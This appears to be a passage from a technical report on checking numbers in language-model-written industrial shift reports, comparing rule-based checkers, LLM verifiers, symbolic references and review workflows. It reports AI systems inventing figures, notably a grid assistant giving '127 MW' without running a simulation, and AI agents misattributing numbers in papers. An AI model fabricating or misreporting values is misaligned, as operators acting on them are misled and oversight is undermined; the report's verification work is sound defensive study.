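| "Within limits" | Minimum and maximum for the period | The channel's alarm limits |
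| "Stable" | Largest departure from the mean | An agreed margin, such as 5% |
| "Rose" | Last hour's mean minus the first hour's | The smallest change that isn't just noise |
| "Well above" | Percentage difference | An agreed margin |
| "Highest", "only", "all" | The same statistic for every pump | A list of the pumps included |

Checking a claim against the wrong statistic can reverse the verdict. If the alarm limit for the bearings is 70 °C, pump A's mean of 64.0 °C is within it but its maximum of 71.4 °C is not, so the claim that the temperature stayed within limits is false. The choice of margin can also change the verdict. Pump A's discharge pressure peaked at 6.8 bar, 9.7% above its mean, so it wasn't stable if "stable" means staying within 5% of the mean. With a 10% margin, it could count as stable if its minimum was also within 10% of the mean.

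If engineers can't agree on a margin, the model could print the range beside the word, as in "stable, between 5.9 and 6.8 bar". The checker can then verify both numbers, and the operator can judge whether "stable" is accurate. Without a margin or a range, the checker should leave the claim undecided.

Thresholds also affect how serious a numerical error is. Thomson and colleagues point out that reporting 9 rebounds as 10 can be worse than reporting them as 8, because a "double-double" depends on reaching ten. Similarly, if a bearing's limit is 70 °C and its peak was 71 °C, reporting 69 °C is a more serious error than reporting 73 °C.

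A wrong number can make the words around it wrong too. In another of Thomson and colleagues' examples, a model wrote that monthly production of a tank destroyer "increased" to 50, then 93, then 96. The last figure should have been 44. Replacing only the number would leave a sentence that describes a fall as an increase. A program that corrects a number should therefore also recheck the words that depend on it.

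## Using a trained model as the verifier

A learned verifier is a trained model that takes a claim and some evidence and predicts whether the evidence supports the claim. A program with fixed rules can check only the wording its programmers planned for, so it may have to leave a sentence like "The pump ran warmer toward evening, near 70" undecided. A learned verifier can handle loose wording, synonyms and simple sums without a separate rule for each, but some of its predictions are wrong.

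### What the verifier reads

The verifier needs the claim, enough surrounding text to show what the claim is about, and the records that could support it. It also needs a criterion for what counts as support. Older systems learn this criterion from labeled examples, while current language models can follow written instructions.

One approach uses a model trained on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. *Two Reproductions of a Human-Assessed Comparative Evaluation* (Huidrom, Dušek and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2020 system of this kind. A template turns each record into a plain sentence. The model then checks whether the report follows from these sentences, to find unsupported content, and whether each sentence follows from the report, to find omissions. For claim 2, the template sentence would be "Pump B's maximum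 bearing temperature was 64.0 °C", which contradicts a peak of 71.4 °C.

The system made mistakes that matter for sensor reports. It passed a text that said a football club "was at" its manager and "manages" one of its players, which had the right names but the wrong relations between them. It also raised false alarms when a text gave a value in a different format from the data, such as metres instead of kilometres. It is hard to say how common these mistakes were because the annotators' counts varied. They first attributed 7 of 100 disagreements between the system and human ratings to value formats, but only 3 when they repeated the exercise. A new pair of annotators attributed 10 to formats.

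### The Charles-UPF system of 2021

The best automatic entry in the 2021 basketball competition came from Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University. *Text-in-Context* (Kasner, Mille and Dušek, 2021) describes how it works.

1. Hand-written rules turn the game's statistics into about 112 sentences. Some state facts from the table, and others state facts derived from it, such as which team led at half-time.
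2. For each sentence of the story, the system uses embeddings to find the 40 fact sentences closest to it in meaning. It has to select because the model in the next step can read only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time.
3. RoBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned for the task, reads the selected facts and the story's sentence. It labels each token as correct or as one of the competition's types of error.

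In one example, a story credited DeMarre Carroll with 14 points, five rebounds, one assist and one steal. The selected facts included "DeMarre Carroll did not play" and statistics for Patrick Patterson, who had the same points, rebounds and assists but no steals. The system marked the name and one number as wrong.

| Type of error | Error recall | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.777 | 0.750 |
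| Name | 0.750 | 0.846 |
| Word | 0.514 | 0.483 |
| Context | 0 | None raised |

The Relation Generation metric caught about a third of the number errors in an earlier set of stories. The derived facts probably explain part of the improvement, since they let the system check half-time scores and winning margins that are not recorded separately.

The system depended heavily on errors that people had marked. Its training data combined the 60 annotated stories with human-written stories in which a program had planted errors by swapping names and changing numbers. In development tests with the final settings, training on planted errors alone gave a recall of 0.17, and adding the annotated stories raised it to 0.61. Other verifiers trained only on planted errors could have similarly low recall.

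In one version trained only on planted errors, raising the share of altered names and numbers in the training text from a quarter to three-quarters increased recall from 0.17 to 0.30 but cut precision from 0.71 to 0.44. Kasner and colleagues think the model adapts to how common errors are in its training data. If so, a model trained on text full of errors will probably flag too many numbers in text where only 1% of them are wrong.

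The system couldn't detect errors that depend on earlier sentences because it checked each sentence separately. Suppose a report says "Pump B ran all shift. Its bearing peaked at 71.4 °C," but that reading came from another pump. The second sentence alone doesn't identify the pump, so the model can't detect the error. The system missed misleading contexts and wrong uses of "the only other" for the same reason. The team suggested also giving the model the surrounding sentences, which is easy now because current models can process a whole report at once.

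### Claude Opus 5.5 and the agents' papers

Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested a much newer verifier, Claude Opus 5.5, on the research papers written by AI agents. They gave it the annotators' guide, the text around each number and the three best-matching entries from the agent's files. The model chose one of the annotators' four labels, and the researchers counted "traceable" as a confirmation.

The model confirmed about 95% of the 158 traceable results, while the deterministic checker, which scores shared words and tests near-miss values, confirmed 49%. But the model also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported results, compared with 7 for the checker. All 19 were real values attributed to the wrong source. The model rejected all six values that annotators had labeled "not found", so its weakness was misattribution, the more common error in these papers.

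To compare the methods on one scale, we can count every number that a method doesn't confirm as a flag.

| Method | Errors caught | Error recall | Flags that are right | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence check | 3 of 53 | 6% | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Context checker | 46 of 53 | 87% | 46 of 126 | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34 of 53 | 64% | about 34 of 42 | about 81% |

The context checker catches the most errors, but nearly two-thirds of its flags are false. The language model misses about a third of the errors and raises only about 8 false flags. The better choice depends on how many flags an engineer has time to review and how much harm a missed error would do.

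These counts are unweighted and come from a stratified sample, so they don't estimate rates for all the numbers in the papers. The researchers oversampled numbers that the checker had certified, so the 7 errors among them are overrepresented, and the checker's true error recall is probably above 87%. The effect on the language model's figures is harder to predict.

The precision figures also come from a sample in which a quarter of the results were wrong. If only 1% were wrong, the precision of the language model's flags would fall to about 11%.

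### The verifier depends on the evidence it gets

The language model in this test saw only three entries, which a program had selected because their values matched the number in the paper. It couldn't search for others, so if none of the three was the true source, a correct number would look unsupported.

Selecting records by value also leaves out the most useful evidence against a misattributed number. For claim 2, the program would retrieve pump A's maximum of 71.4 °C. The model could detect that the record is for pump A and the sentence is about pump B, but it would not have pump B's maximum, 64.0 °C. A plant should therefore also retrieve the record that the sentence refers to, whatever its value. A small station could give the model the whole table.

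There is some evidence that this would help. Yang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to find wrong table references in other models' answers. It sometimes missed errors because the answer it was checking swayed it. When they also gave it the correct answer to the original question, people who inspected its verdicts found about 93% of them right. A shift report has no answer key, but a value looked up by name could serve much the same purpose.

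Yang and colleagues also trained a model with 4 billion parameters to detect these errors. Its average F1 was 78.2%, about 9 points higher than before training. A model of that size can run on a plant's own computers, which is useful where the control network has no internet connection. But at that F1 it still misses many errors or raises many false alarms, and the researchers tested it on answers to questions about tables, not on reports.

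### Two judges can give different results

The verdict also depends on which model gives it and how that model is set up. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 rejudge 30 of the agents' papers, using the same instructions and scoring rules as the benchmark's official judge, GPT-6-Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 of the 30, while GPT-6-Astra had passed 6. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 7 papers that GPT-6-Astra had failed, and failed 1 that GPT-6-Astra had passed.

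Running the same judge again would not have revealed this, because a judge can be consistent and still be too lenient or too strict. The official judge graded every paper four times, and its pass or fail verdict changed between runs for only 11 of 135 papers. When the second judge graded a paper more than once, it gave the same result on at least 98% of the individual criteria. The two judges agreed with each other on 82% of the criteria.

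Nobody checked the disputed criteria by hand, so we don't know which judge was more accurate. The judges also ran in different software with different access to files, so the model may not be the only cause of their disagreement. The second judge was more lenient toward agents from all companies, and most lenient toward those from Anthropic, which also makes Claude. With only 30 papers, the extra leniency toward Anthropic's agents could easily be chance, but it is still a reason for a plant to test whether its verifier is more lenient toward reports written by a model from the same company.

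A judge that reads a whole document may also check only a few of its numbers. The benchmark averaged about 2.4 number-tracing criteria per paper, while the papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues could check contained about 147 eligible numbers each. The agent opus-5.5 did well on the judge's criteria, but the deterministic checker could certify only 14% of its numbers. The researchers suggest that its headline results were right and many of its other numbers were harder to trace, but they would need more labels to confirm this. A plant can avoid this problem by asking its verifier about each number separately.

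Any change to the model, its instructions or its evidence can change the verdicts. The plant should rerun its labeled test set after each change, even when the new model is supposed to be better.

### Asking a model to mark the errors itself

In the tests above, software picked out each claim for the model. Language models can also read a whole text and mark the errors, as Thomson and Reiter's annotators did. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (*LLMs as Span Annotators*, 2025) tested six models on 1,200 short texts written from weather, football and smartphone data. They compared each model's marks with those of crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test. A mark earned partial credit if it covered some of the same characters and had the same error category.

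| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.18 | 0.19 |

These scores understate the models' accuracy. The researchers inspected 108 of the models' marks and 108 of the crowd workers' marks, and judged 48% of the models' marks and 45% of the crowd workers' marks fully correct. Because the crowd workers' marks were the reference, a model could lose points for being more accurate than the crowd worker. The table also covers every kind of error, including awkward phrasing and repetition, so it doesn't give a recall for wrong numbers.

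*Real-World Summarization* (2025) also found low agreement. Ignoring error categories, the overlap between two people's marks had an F1 of about 0.28 to 0.34, compared with about 0.16 to 0.23 between a person and the model Gemma 3. Marking errors in running text is hard for people too, and judging one number at a time will give clearer measurements.

In Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues' study, o3-mini cost $3.60 per 1,000 texts, compared with about $500 for crowd workers. Removing the detailed guidelines from the prompt cut Llama 3.3's F1 from 0.20 to 0.11 on a development set. Better instructions might not fix some of the remaining errors, such as models reporting that the data had no wind speeds when it did.

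### When someone changes the number

In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) tested verifiers on altered numbers. They took real claims from fact-checking sites, each with its evidence, and changed the numbers so that true claims became false. The table shows how often three of the models gave the right verdict without seeing any examples.

| Claim | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
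| True and unaltered | 76% | 83% | 87% |
| Number replaced with a random one of the same length | 89% | 97% | 91% |
| Number raised by 10% and written in words | 86% | 84% | 69% |
| Minus sign added to a percentage | 33% | 55% | 63% |
| Digits hidden behind # signs | 20% | 26% | 11% |

The models usually detected numbers that had been replaced at random. They did much worse with minus-sign errors, which they often treated as typos. In a plant, such an error could make a fall in pressure look like a rise. When the digits were hidden, the models tended to fill in the number from the evidence and then label the claim true. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

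GPT-5 also rejected 24% of the true claims. A plant with few errors in its reports could not use a verifier with that many false alarms. However, GPT-5 was checking these claims against long articles, which are harder to read than a table of sensor values.

Showing a model examples of altered claims made it stricter. With the examples, the reasoning version of Qwen3-32B rejected 90% of the numbers that had been raised by 10%, up from 78%, but it also accepted fewer of the unaltered true claims, 71% instead of 86%. Aarnes and Setty found the same change in the models' reasoning. One model treated $330,000 as close enough to $300,000 without the examples, but called the difference significant after seeing them.

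Rounding can make a verifier reject true claims. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted only 61% of true claims after Aarnes and Setty rounded the numbers and added "about". In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), Llama 3.3 often labeled a claim false if it involved any rounding, until the researchers changed its instructions. Most of the claims that Qwen3 labeled false also differed from the data only by minor rounding.

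A language model's tolerance for numerical differences shifts with the prompt. Ordinary code can apply the half-unit rule exactly and never mistakes a minus sign for a hyphen. A plant can have code compare the values and use the model only to decide whether the sentence and the record describe the same quantity.

### Fixed rules, a model, or both

Fixed rules do very well when someone has defined exactly what to check. In *From Prose to Properties*, He, Liu and Chen (2026) turned claims in research papers into executable tests that specify which values to compare, for which cases and with what tolerance. They then planted 553 errors in the papers' tables.

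| Method | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| Fixed tests | 553 (100%) |
| Language model | 342 (62%) |
| Language model with a calculator | 319 (58%) |

The fixed tests also raised no false alarms on 19 valid cases. The calculator didn't help the language model, which suggests that arithmetic was not its main difficulty. Both versions of the model took nine to ten times as long per check as the fixed tests.

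However, He and colleagues could write a faithful test and connect it to evidence for only 54 of 243 claims (22%), and those tests produced a verdict on 40. A plant should be able to cover far more of its reports because the same few kinds of claim recur every shift, but the rules will never cover every sentence.

*Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) reports a similar result on a smaller scale. Its fixed checks caught all 27 defects planted in medical manuscripts, while a language model with a single general prompt missed whole classes of them. The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers planted the kinds of defects their checks were built to find.

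On less tidy material, fixed rules tend to catch more errors than a language model but raise more false alarms. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), a deterministic checker of molecular formulas had a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.51, while a language model had a recall of 0.71 and a precision of 0.86. The agents' papers show the same pattern. The deterministic checker also returns the correct value, which is needed to correct the report as well as flag it.

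The argument for combining the two methods is that they make different mistakes. *Beyond fabrication* reports results for both on 129 numbers held out from tuning. Its totals imply the following breakdown.

| Context checker | Claude Opus 5.5 | Numbers | Traceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms | Confirms | 52 | 51 (98%) |
| Confirms | Doesn't confirm | 5 | 0 |
| Doesn't confirm | Confirms | 50 | 40 (80%) |
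| Doesn't confirm | Doesn't confirm | 22 | 3 (14%) |

When both methods accepted a number, it was almost always traceable. The checker wrongly certified 6 numbers and the model wrongly accepted 11, but they shared only one of these errors, which is about what we would expect if their mistakes were unrelated.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend letting the checker certify what it can and using the language model to sort the rest for human review. Their results suggest that the model should also check the certified numbers. It rejected 5 of the 6 that the checker had wrongly certified and none of the 51 correct ones. The sample is small, but this second check takes little extra work.

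A plant that flagged every number either method failed to confirm would have caught 34 of the 35 errors in this sample, but only 34 of its 77 flags would have been correct. Flagging only the numbers the language model rejected would have caught 24 errors with 27 flags. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) found a similar gain in recall when detecting planted errors in the actions of medical AI agents. A rule-based checker caught 71% of the errors, a majority vote of language models caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%.

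Combining a language model with a lookup by name would suit a plant better than the context checker, but none of these studies does this. The lookup, together with a program that redoes the arithmetic, could settle all six claims in the pump report. The model would handle sentences like "near 70 toward evening", where the rules can't identify the record. It could also recheck the claims the rules had certified, in case the extraction step had misread the pump's name or dropped the time window.

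We also don't know how well a current model would distinguish forty nearly identical pumps. Given one claim and a few records, it would probably detect the mismatch between "pump A" in the record and "pump B" in the sentence. But Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 40% of the misattributed numbers in the agents' papers, where the labels often differed by more than one letter. The verifier therefore needs the same test on planted swaps as the context checker.

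## Deciding what reaches the operator

The checkers described so far look for errors after a model has written its numbers. A plant can prevent some of those errors by having the model choose a record and letting ordinary code fill in the value. The plant also has to decide what to show the operator when no checker can confirm a number.

### Letting software insert the values

*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called SymGen. The model receives data in which every value has a field name, and it writes text with field names where the values should go. A program then replaces each name with its value. For claim 1, the model would write "Pump A's discharge pressure averaged", followed by a field name such as pump_A.pressure.mean, which the program would replace with 6.2.

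The program copies values exactly, so the model can't turn 6.2 into 6.5. References can also contain arithmetic. For the combined flow, the model would refer to the sum of the two flow fields, and the program would calculate 214. But the model still chooses the calculation, and in one of the researchers' examples it wrongly added 1 to a value. It can also type a number directly instead of using a reference, so the invented 104 m³/h could still get into a report. A plant should therefore reject any measurement the model types itself.

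If the model refers to a field that doesn't exist, the program prints "undefined". In tests on basketball stories, this happened in at most 4% of the texts for any combination of model and instructions. Printing "undefined" is much safer than printing a plausible wrong number, because any reader can see that something is missing.

The models nearly always chose the right field. Three of the researchers judged the references in stories about 20 games, and 99.8% of GPT-3.5's and 99.5% of GPT-4's fitted the sentence. The researchers also tried adding references afterwards, with a program that searched each finished story for values from the data. It was right only 35% of the time on GPT-3.5's stories and 46% on GPT-4's. Evidently, it is much easier to record where a number came from during writing than to work it out later.

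These results may not carry over to a plant with forty similar pumps, where two tags may differ by one character. A basketball player's name makes the right row much easier to identify.

### References to the wrong record

If the model uses pump A's maximum in a sentence about pump B, the program prints 71.4 °C and claim 2 is as wrong as before. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that the reference can be accurate while the text around it is false.

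*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes checking each number when it is displayed. The model writes the number inside a tag that names a record, and the display code looks up the record and compares the two values. It adds a "verified" mark if they match and a warning if they don't. A number without a tag gets no mark. Only the display code can add the mark, so the model can't fake it by writing a tick or the word "verified".

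The plant chooses how closely the values must match. In a demonstration that required exact equality, the model's figure of 5.69% for economic growth in the Philippines got a warning because the stored value was 5.69201612823412. The protocol's rounding option can be too lenient, because it rounds both numbers before comparing them. If the plant allowed rounding to whole numbers, a reported 6.4 would match a stored 5.7, since both round to 6. The half-unit rule would reject 6.4, because its tolerance depends on the digits the model wrote.

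The protocol doesn't yet cover derived numbers, so the combined flow of 214 m³/h would appear without a mark. Solatorio also gives no figures for how reliably models add the tags.

*VERITYGATE* describes a checker for model-written explanations of credit card recommendations. Alongside its prose, the model must list its claims, giving the type of each claim and the records, names and numbers it uses. The checker then applies four tests, called gates.

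1. Every record the model cites exists.
2. Every name is on a list of names from the data.
3. Every number is on a list of numbers from the data.
4. The cited records are of the right type for the claim. A comparison, for example, must cite a record that compares two cards.

Only claims that pass all four checks reach the user. The checker never reads the prose, so it misses any name or number the model leaves out of its list. When three people rated 25 claims, all three rejected one that the checker had accepted. The model had listed no names or numbers for that claim, so the checker had nothing to test.

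All three methods would accept claim 2 if the model cited pump A's record.

| Method | What it guarantees | Why claim 2 passes |
|---|---|---|
| SymGen | The printed value is the one in the named field | The field contains 71.4 |
| Proof-Carrying Numbers | A number marked "verified" matches the record it cites | The cited record contains 71.4 |
| VerityGate | The listed records, names and numbers all occur in the data, and the records are of the right type | "Pump B", 71.4 and a record of maximum temperature all exist |

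To catch the error, a program has to compare the record's labels with the words of the sentence, as it would for the hidden tags discussed earlier. The program could instead print the labels with the value. The model would ask for a record, and the report would read "Pump A, maximum bearing temperature: 71.4 °C". If the model asked for the wrong record, the report would contain a true statement about the wrong pump. The operator might miss a reading they needed, but would not be wrongly told that pump B was running hot. The text would be less fluent, and the model could still draw a wrong conclusion in the next sentence.

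Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect that most of the misattributed numbers they found would disappear if software copied each value straight from a result file. That seems too optimistic for errors like claim 2, because this prevents copying mistakes but the agent still has to pick the right result. The agents in the study already inserted many computed values this way, and the researchers don't report whether those numbers were more reliable.

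### Fixed detectors with a model to explain them

Klymenko's alarm explainer, published in November 2026, leaves even less to the model. When a reading departs from its expected level, fixed detectors classify the cause as a process change, an instrument failure or data corruption in transit. If they can't identify the cause, they return "undetermined". A small language model on a local computer then explains the result in two or three sentences.

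The model receives the facts of the incident and a list of eight permitted next steps. The operator sees the model's explanation only if it satisfies six rules.

1. The reply has the required format.
2. It names the cause that the detectors chose.
3. Every number in it matches a number in the facts under the half-unit rule.
4. It recommends a permitted next step for that cause.
5. No sentence asserts a different cause.
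6. It has at most 80 words.

If a reply breaks any rule or the model doesn't respond, the operator instead gets a template with the cause, its meaning, two lines of evidence, the times and a next step. In tests with a failing model server, the template always appeared within about 10 seconds.

Klymenko ran 260 incidents through four models, one of them in two software frameworks, which gave 1,300 explanations. The rules accepted 1,296. The other four all came from one model, which had left out a closing bracket. No explanation contained a number that was missing from the facts.

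The pass rate was high partly because many explanations contained few or no numbers. Only 398 of the 1,296 quoted a measurement from the detectors' evidence. The smallest model did so in 14% of its explanations and mostly repeated the definition of the cause. The largest did so in 65%, but took about 15 seconds per explanation, compared with a quarter of a second for the smallest.

Klymenko then rated 50 of the accepted explanations by hand and judged 46 faithful to the evidence. The other four all came from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Three of them described growing noise as a constant offset in the readings.

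Two more of that model's explanations made the mistake described in the first section, saying a value had been stuck for 40 seconds. *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (Klymenko, 2026) explains that the first detector to fire opens a window of 40 readings, one per second in these tests, and that the system names a cause when the window closes 40 seconds later. The number passed the third rule because it was in the facts, and that rule can't detect a real number used in the wrong role.

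Klymenko noted these two cases but didn't count them as unfaithful. Under this report's definitions both numbers are misattributed, and counting them would lower the result from 46 of 50 to 44 of 50. The operator has little use for the decision delay, so a simple remedy would be to leave it out of the facts given to the model, which then couldn't misuse it.

These results have important limits. The incidents were synthetic, and the only rater, Klymenko, had also built the system. With a sample of only 50, the true share of faithful explanations could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 98%, even if the ratings were perfect.

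The rules also can't correct the detectors. The detectors identified the wrong cause in 26 of the 260 incidents, and every accepted explanation of those incidents repeated the error, as the second rule requires. Using the models to identify the cause would have been worse, because with the same evidence they were right in 47 to 59% of incidents, compared with 90% for the detectors.

Real signals are harder. When Klymenko added artificial faults to recordings from an industrial test rig, the detectors identified the right cause for 84.5% of the faults they detected and raised 3.6 false alarms an hour. An operator would get about 29 false alarms in an eight-hour shift, each with a fluent explanation. On synthetic data from a single channel, the detectors usually mistook slow sensor drift for a process change. Of the 207 drifts they detected, they classified 176 as process changes and attributed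 only 2 to the instrument. If pump A's bearing probe slowly drifted upward, the operator would probably read that the bearing was warming.

### The 127 MW answer

The explainer's model always has facts to work from, but a model that has to run a tool to get its facts may answer without running it. The power-grid assistant in *Grid-Mind* did this when it gave "approximately 127 MW" for a limit that was 3.9 MW.

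The assistant's developer responded with three defences. The first is an instruction never to give a specific value that didn't come from a simulation. The second is a fixed rule that recognises questions about maximum capacity and runs the simulation without waiting for the model to request it. The third is a validator that searches the answer for patterns such as a number followed by "MW". If it finds one and the model ran no analysis during that turn, it adds a warning that the user should request a simulation.

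The validator would have caught the original error, but it leaves the number in place, so the user would still read "127 MW" and might remember the figure better than the warning. It also checks the turn as a whole rather than each number, so it would add no warning if the model ran one simulation and then invented an unrelated capacity in the same answer.

No good evidence yet shows how much these defences help. The developer tested two models on eight capacity questions each, with and without the fixed rule and the validator. Neither model invented a number, so the original failure didn't recur even without the defences. Eight questions are also too few to measure a rare error.

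The fixed rule is probably the most useful of the three for a plant. Most shift reports need the same averages, maximums and totals, so code can calculate them before the model starts writing, without relying on the model to run the calculations. For unusual questions, a stricter validator could remove any number that doesn't match a tool's output from the same turn.

### How many flags would people have to review?

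Suppose a large plant's reports contain 4,000 numbers a week, and 2% of them are wrong. That gives 80 wrong numbers and 3,920 correct ones. If the plant flags every number that a checker fails to confirm, then

errors caught = N · p · R

false flags = N · (1 − p) · (1 − C)

where N is the number of claims, p is the share that are wrong, R is the error recall, and C is the certification recall.

On the labeled numbers from the AI agents' papers, the context checker's error recall was 87%, compared with 64% for Claude Opus 5.5. Its certification recall was 49%, compared with about 95% for Claude Opus 5.5. Applying these rates to the 4,000 numbers gives the following results.

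| Method | Errors caught | Errors missed | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context checker | about 69 | about 11 | about 2,000 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 51 | about 29 | about 200 | 20% |

If each flag takes a minute to review, the context checker creates about 34 hours of work a week and the language model about 4. Checking all 4,000 numbers by hand would take 67 hours. The context checker catches 18 more errors than the language model, but each extra error means reviewing about 100 more flags. That could be worthwhile for bearing temperatures, where a missed error might ruin a pump, but hardly for routine flow figures.

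The context checker could raise even more false flags, about 2,500 at the reweighted certification recall of 35% that Alfaqeeh and colleagues report.

Using both methods lets the plant's engineers review the most suspicious numbers first. At the combined rates from the previous section, they could start with the roughly 170 numbers that neither method confirmed, about 43 of which would be real errors. If they had time to review every number that at least one method failed to confirm, they would find about 78 of the 80 errors, but would also have to check about 1,800 false flags.

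All these rates come from research papers, not plant reports, and could be too high or too low. Clear, consistent labels in a plant's data might help the context checker confirm more correct numbers. But the checker also tends to confirm numbers swapped between similar pumps, so it could catch far fewer than 69 errors at a plant where swaps are common. A plant should replace these rates with ones from its own test set before hiring anyone to review flags. The figures also assume that the reviewer recognises every real error, which is doubtful when only one flag in 30 is right.

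Inserting values by reference could reduce the load. Nobody has measured how often the model chooses the wrong field on plant data, but if it did so as rarely as in the basketball tests, 9 to 19 of 4,000 references would be wrong, compared with 80 wrong numbers in this example.

### What to do with an unconfirmed number

When a checker can't confirm a number, the plant can withhold it, mark it, show the source record beside it or send it to a person.

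Withholding the number prevents anyone from acting on it, but also removes information. Both bearing temperatures in the pump report are wrong, so a gate that deleted them would leave the operator with none. If the alarm limit is 70 °C, the operator would not learn from the report that pump A had exceeded it.

Deleting rejected claims can remove a lot of content. In *VERITYGATE*, the checker sent rejected claims back to the model for one attempt at repair, then deleted those that still failed. Afterwards, 24.7% of GPT-4o-mini's explanations had no claims left, compared with 1.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Most of the deleted claims failed because they cited the wrong type of record, and many may have contained correct numbers.

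Withholding a whole report because of one unconfirmed number is even harder to justify. If a checker has a 50% chance of confirming each correct number, independently of the others, a report with six correct numbers has a 1.6% chance of passing. Raising the 50% to 95% raises the report's chance to 74%. An all-or-nothing gate works for Klymenko's explainer because its texts are short and rarely fail its rules. In a longer report, the system should replace only the sentences that fail.

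The replacement sentence should come from the data. For claim 2, a template could print "Pump B's maximum bearing temperature was 64.0 °C". Replacing the whole sentence is safer than correcting only the number, because the surrounding words may depend on the wrong value.

**Marking** keeps the text intact and leaves the decision to the reader. But the context checker would put warnings on half of the correct numbers, and operators would soon learn to ignore them. Solatorio marks confirmed numbers instead, so a missing mark means only that nobody has checked the number. Readers may interpret a missing mark differently, and Solatorio leaves their behaviour as a question for future work. A mark can also make an error more convincing. The context checker would mark the 71.4 °C in claim 2 as "verified", giving the operator more reason to inspect the wrong pump.

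**Showing the source record** lets the reader check the number without searching for it. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested this with 60 people, who each judged whether four basketball summaries agreed with the data. In two of the four, hovering over a number brought up a label naming the field it came from. In a practice example, the text gave Stephen Curry 38 points instead of 37, and the label showed that 38 was his team's three-point shooting percentage.

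People took 20% less time and felt more confident when they could see the sources, but they were no better at finding errors. This is discouraging because the researchers had created each error by swapping in a reference to a different field, and the label showed which field it was. The study had only about 60 faulty summaries in each condition, too few to rule out a modest benefit. Still, a plant shouldn't assume that operators will notice the difference between "pump A" and "pump B" in a pop-up label.

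It would probably help more if software compared the values and displayed both. In the diabetes system that Shueh and colleagues built, a failed check opens a panel below the report that shows the report's claim next to what the patient's record supports. In one test, the researchers changed a report to describe a patient's blood glucose as rising, and the panel showed that it was stable according to the record. The doctor can accept or override each flag. Tables of the original records appear below the panel and come from the database without passing through a language model. The researchers tested whether the checks caught errors, but not whether doctors responded correctly to the flags.

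For claim 2, the panel should show pump B's maximum of 64.0 °C, because the sentence names pump B. Showing pump A's 71.4 °C instead might wrongly reassure the operator, because it matches the number in the claim.

**Sending the number to a person** works best when that person has time and isn't the operator on duty. An engineer can review the day's flags the next morning, which is soon enough for a maintenance log but too late for an alarm. The choice should therefore depend on both what the checker found and how urgent the information is. Reasonable rules for the pumping station would be as follows.

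| Result of the check | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| The record confirms the number | The model's sentence |
| The record contradicts the number | A template sentence with the record's value |
| Undecided, and the number is routine | The model's sentence, with the most likely record beside it |
| Undecided, and the number could change what the operator does now | The readings themselves, without the model's sentence |

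An engineer would later review the contradicted and undecided claims. Nobody has tested this combination. To apply the last row, plant staff must decide in advance which channels are urgent, and any channel with an alarm limit is an obvious place to start.

The plant should also keep every original sentence, including those it replaced, together with the engineer's verdict. Shueh and colleagues' system keeps a similar log of its check results. Over time, the verdicts would show what share of the flags are correct. The engineer would also have to check a random sample of unflagged numbers to estimate how many errors get through.
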